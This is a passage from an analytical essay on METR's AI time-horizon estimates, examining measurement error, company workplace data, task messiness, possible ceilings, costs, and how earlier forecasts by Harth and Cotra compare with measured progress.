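In the third row, the model has a better record but a lower 50% horizon. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks, and fitting these failures makes the logistic curve fall gently, which raises its estimate for long tasks. Without them, the curve falls more steeply, so the 50% horizon drops while the 80% horizon almost doubles, to more than two hours.

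Errors in the task lengths also tend to raise the estimated horizon of the best models. About 80% of METR's estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. Some tasks are among the longest in the collection only because METR overestimated their length, and a model that solves one gets credit for a longer task than it completed.

The last row depends on very few tasks. About 15% of the collection is public, and Opus 4.6 did especially well on a few public research tasks that involve optimising code. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on these tasks, and the model is good at such work in general. METR's researcher considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

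These errors matter less for the trend than for any single figure. If every horizon were 60% too high, the doubling time would not change. The trend would be too steep if only the newest models' horizons were overestimated. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled about every 4.5 months. METR's researcher couldn't rule out a reduction of up to 60% to account for noisy task lengths. If only Opus 4.6's horizon were that much lower, the doubling time would rise to about 5.5 months.

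Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, question whether equal steps on METR's chart mean equal progress. They analysed the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks and estimated from the data how a task's difficulty for AI increases with the time it takes humans. Difficulty rose fairly steadily over most of the range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. For some models with horizons in that flat region, the new estimates fell outside METR's confidence intervals.

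Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. Their own estimates of each model's ability, rescaled to fit METR's chart, followed almost the same path as METR's horizons. Their result matters more for the future, because nobody knows how difficulty increases for tasks longer than 30 hours. If week-long and month-long tasks are about equally hard for AI, the horizon could rise sharply after a small improvement. If difficulty increases steeply over that range, the horizon could seem to stall while models keep improving.

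### The same agents at work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports how the company's agents did on research tasks that its staff gave them. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents succeeded without help an estimated 46% of the time in October, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

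These figures put the 50% horizon at around three hours, less than a tenth of a working week. The difference is larger at 80% success. Naam found that benchmark extrapolations were 33 times the horizons in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's. He also compared the companies' horizons with an extrapolation for the best models available at the start of September. That extrapolation gave 26.7 hours, while his central estimates were about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google, making the ratios 133 and 177. The smaller ratios are fairer because they compare the same models. But even these rely on horizons that Naam inferred from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, rather than on METR's direct measurements.

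Epoch AI, the research group that publishes the index, tested six models on work its own staff do. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the group's standard for employees, including the two models at the top of the index. This is strong evidence against treating a high benchmark score as proof that a model can replace a colleague, but it gives little indication of whether progress is levelling off.

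In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Anthropic's Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result the others reached in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. The experiment was a pilot with one task, and success could be measured by timing the script.

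### Why both sets of figures can be right

Benchmark tasks are less messy than ordinary work, with a clear scope and automatic scoring. METR rates its tasks on 16 features that make work messy, and according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the average task has 3.2 of them and none has more than eight. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests score it. A patch can pass every test and still be too badly written for a colleague to accept.

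Another difference is that METR times people who are new to a project, while a company is more likely to think of how long its own staff would need. If a newcomer takes four times as long as an insider, a task that METR would count as 12 hours would take the company's staff three hours. This difference alone would account for much of the gap between three hours and 40 hours.

Some tasks at work may also be impossible for an agent, for example because it lacks access to a system or because nobody has told it what the result should look like. Naam answers this objection in his post. Even a modest share of such tasks greatly shortens the 80% horizon. Suppose that 15% of tasks are impossible and that success on the rest follows the curve for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent then has to succeed at 94% of the possible tasks to succeed at 80% overall, so its 80% horizon falls to the task length at which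 the curve is at 94%.

| Share of impossible tasks | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | h | h/4 |
| 15% | 0.7h | h/16 |
| 20% | 0.6h | 0 |

If 15% of tasks are impossible, the 50% horizon is about 11 times the 80% horizon, instead of four times. OpenAI's figures have a similar ratio, at around three hours for the 50% horizon and 12 minutes for the 80% horizon, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. But impossible tasks would lower the 50% horizon by only 30%, so most of the gap in the 50% horizon must have other causes.

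Slower growth would be evidence of a ceiling, but a lower level at work isn't. Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. But success on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% in seven months. If success depends on length as it did for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 50% horizon grew 2.8-fold in that time, doubling every 4.6 months, which is close to METR's rate. Both results can be true if the agents are getting better at long tasks but keep failing for reasons unrelated to length. The company data also cover less than a year, and researchers may give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

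### Extending the line

If the horizon is 40 hours now and doubles every 3.6 months, it will double 3.3 times in a year and reach about 400 hours. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, it will reach only about 130. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of how coding agents affect the software business, counts 167 hours as a working month and 2,000 as a working year. Starting from 40 hours, the time needed to get there is:

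| Length of task | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Working month | 7 months | 14 months |
| Working year | 20 months | 3.3 years |
| Ten working years | 2.7 years | 5.2 years |

According to the study, such dates follow only if the trend continues. Its fit excludes models with horizons above 16 hours because METR considers those measurements unreliable. Even a steady trend may be heading for a ceiling, because such growth usually follows an S-shaped curve, which is almost exactly exponential at first. The three horizons in the next table start at one hour and initially grow at nearly the same rate.

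| Doublings at the initial rate | No ceiling | Ceiling at 1,000 hours | Ceiling at 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 hours | 4 hours | 3.9 hours |
| 4 | 16 hours | 15.8 hours | 13.9 hours |
| 5 | 32 hours | 31 hours | 24 hours |
| 6 | 64 hours | 60 hours | 39 hours |
| 8 | 256 hours | 204 hours | 72 hours |
| 10 | 1,024 hours | 506 hours | 91 hours |

If the time horizon follows an S-curve, its growth rate falls in proportion to the fraction of the ceiling it has reached, so the rate halves only when the horizon is at half the ceiling. Starting from one hour, a horizon with a 100-hour ceiling would reach 24 hours in the time an unlimited one takes to double five times, to 32 hours. METR's uncertainty about a single model's horizon is larger than that difference. The data so far therefore make a ceiling of 20 hours very unlikely, but provide almost no evidence about whether there is one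 at 1,000 hours. METR doesn't fit an S-curve because, with no sign of slowing in the data, tiny changes in the measurements would change the estimated ceiling enormously.

Very long tasks may also be less of an obstacle than their length suggests. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people or agents could do them in parallel. Ajeya Cotra, the METR researcher who wrote *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, points out that most large projects can be partly divided in this way. Debugging one failing test is hard to divide, but teams routinely split a month's work into pieces. If large projects could be divided perfectly, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size. Cotra thinks they probably can't be, because people benefit from understanding the whole project they are working on, and dividing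 a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

Checking will also get harder as the tasks get longer. To time four people on one task that takes a working month, METR would have to pay for 668 hours of work, and some of the people might fail.

### What longer tasks cost

A time horizon doesn't include the price of the attempt. METR limits the text and time an agent may use but checks that the limit was generous enough. A company also has to pay for the failures. Suppose a 40-hour task costs $4,000 in wages, an agent succeeds half the time, and a person needs four hours, or $400, to check each attempt. One success takes two attempts on average, so the agent saves money only if an attempt costs less than $1,600. At OpenAI, the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, which comes to about $600,000 over 250 working days. (Running its own models presumably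 costs OpenAI less than that.)

The computation needed for training is the larger concern for the trend. If every doubling of the horizon took twice as much training computation, a doubling every 3.6 months would require ten times as much each year and a thousand times as much in three years. No company could pay for that for long. Better methods reduce the need for computation, but some of the recent gains may be hard to repeat. A developer that uses 1% of its training computation for reinforcement learning can increase that share fiftyfold without buying more chips. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as total training computation. Growth in the horizon would then slow without reaching a ceiling.

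AI may offset this by speeding up the search for better methods. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether this is happening at one company. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the increase to AI doing research and saw no strong diminishing returns. Outsiders can't check these findings properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

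Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes that research has become about twice as fast without a shortage of computation stopping it, which rules out the most pessimistic views. He still thinks a shortage could slow research later, and that some new methods may work only in larger training runs. If so, progress would depend on ever more computation even if AI did all the research.

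### How earlier forecasts fared

In February 2025, Harth expected models to gain perhaps one more reliable step every so many months. Put crudely, the horizon would grow by the same number of minutes each month. From GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it grew by about 2.5 minutes a month. At that rate, it would have reached an hour and a half by February 2026. METR measured 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and even the lower end of its interval is over five hours.

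This version is not quite fair to Harth because a step isn't a fixed number of minutes, and he expected growth on this scale to look accelerating, though not exponential. But growth has remained exponential, and the doubling time has shortened. Even Greenblatt's doubling time of six months was too long for software tasks. These figures provide little evidence about Harth's doubts over hard-to-verify reasoning and the invention of new concepts, and it is too early to judge his estimate that human-level AI is more than ten years away.

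Cotra expected exponential growth but still guessed too low. On 14 January 2026, when the best measured horizon was about five hours, the long-term trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised this to a median of 24 hours because growth seemed to have sped up, and gave a 20% chance of more than 40. Opus 4.6 followed a few weeks later, with an estimated horizon of 12 hours. Of the 19 software tasks in METR's collection that were longer than eight hours, it solved 14 at least some of the time, but only four reliably. In March, Cotra called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it.

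The November figure of about a working week is well above her first median but less than half her second forecast. At one doubling every 3.6 months, going from 40 hours to 100 takes almost five months. Her second forecast could still turn out right, because the new collection of tasks differs from the one she had in mind and developers have since released stronger models than GPT-6 Astra.
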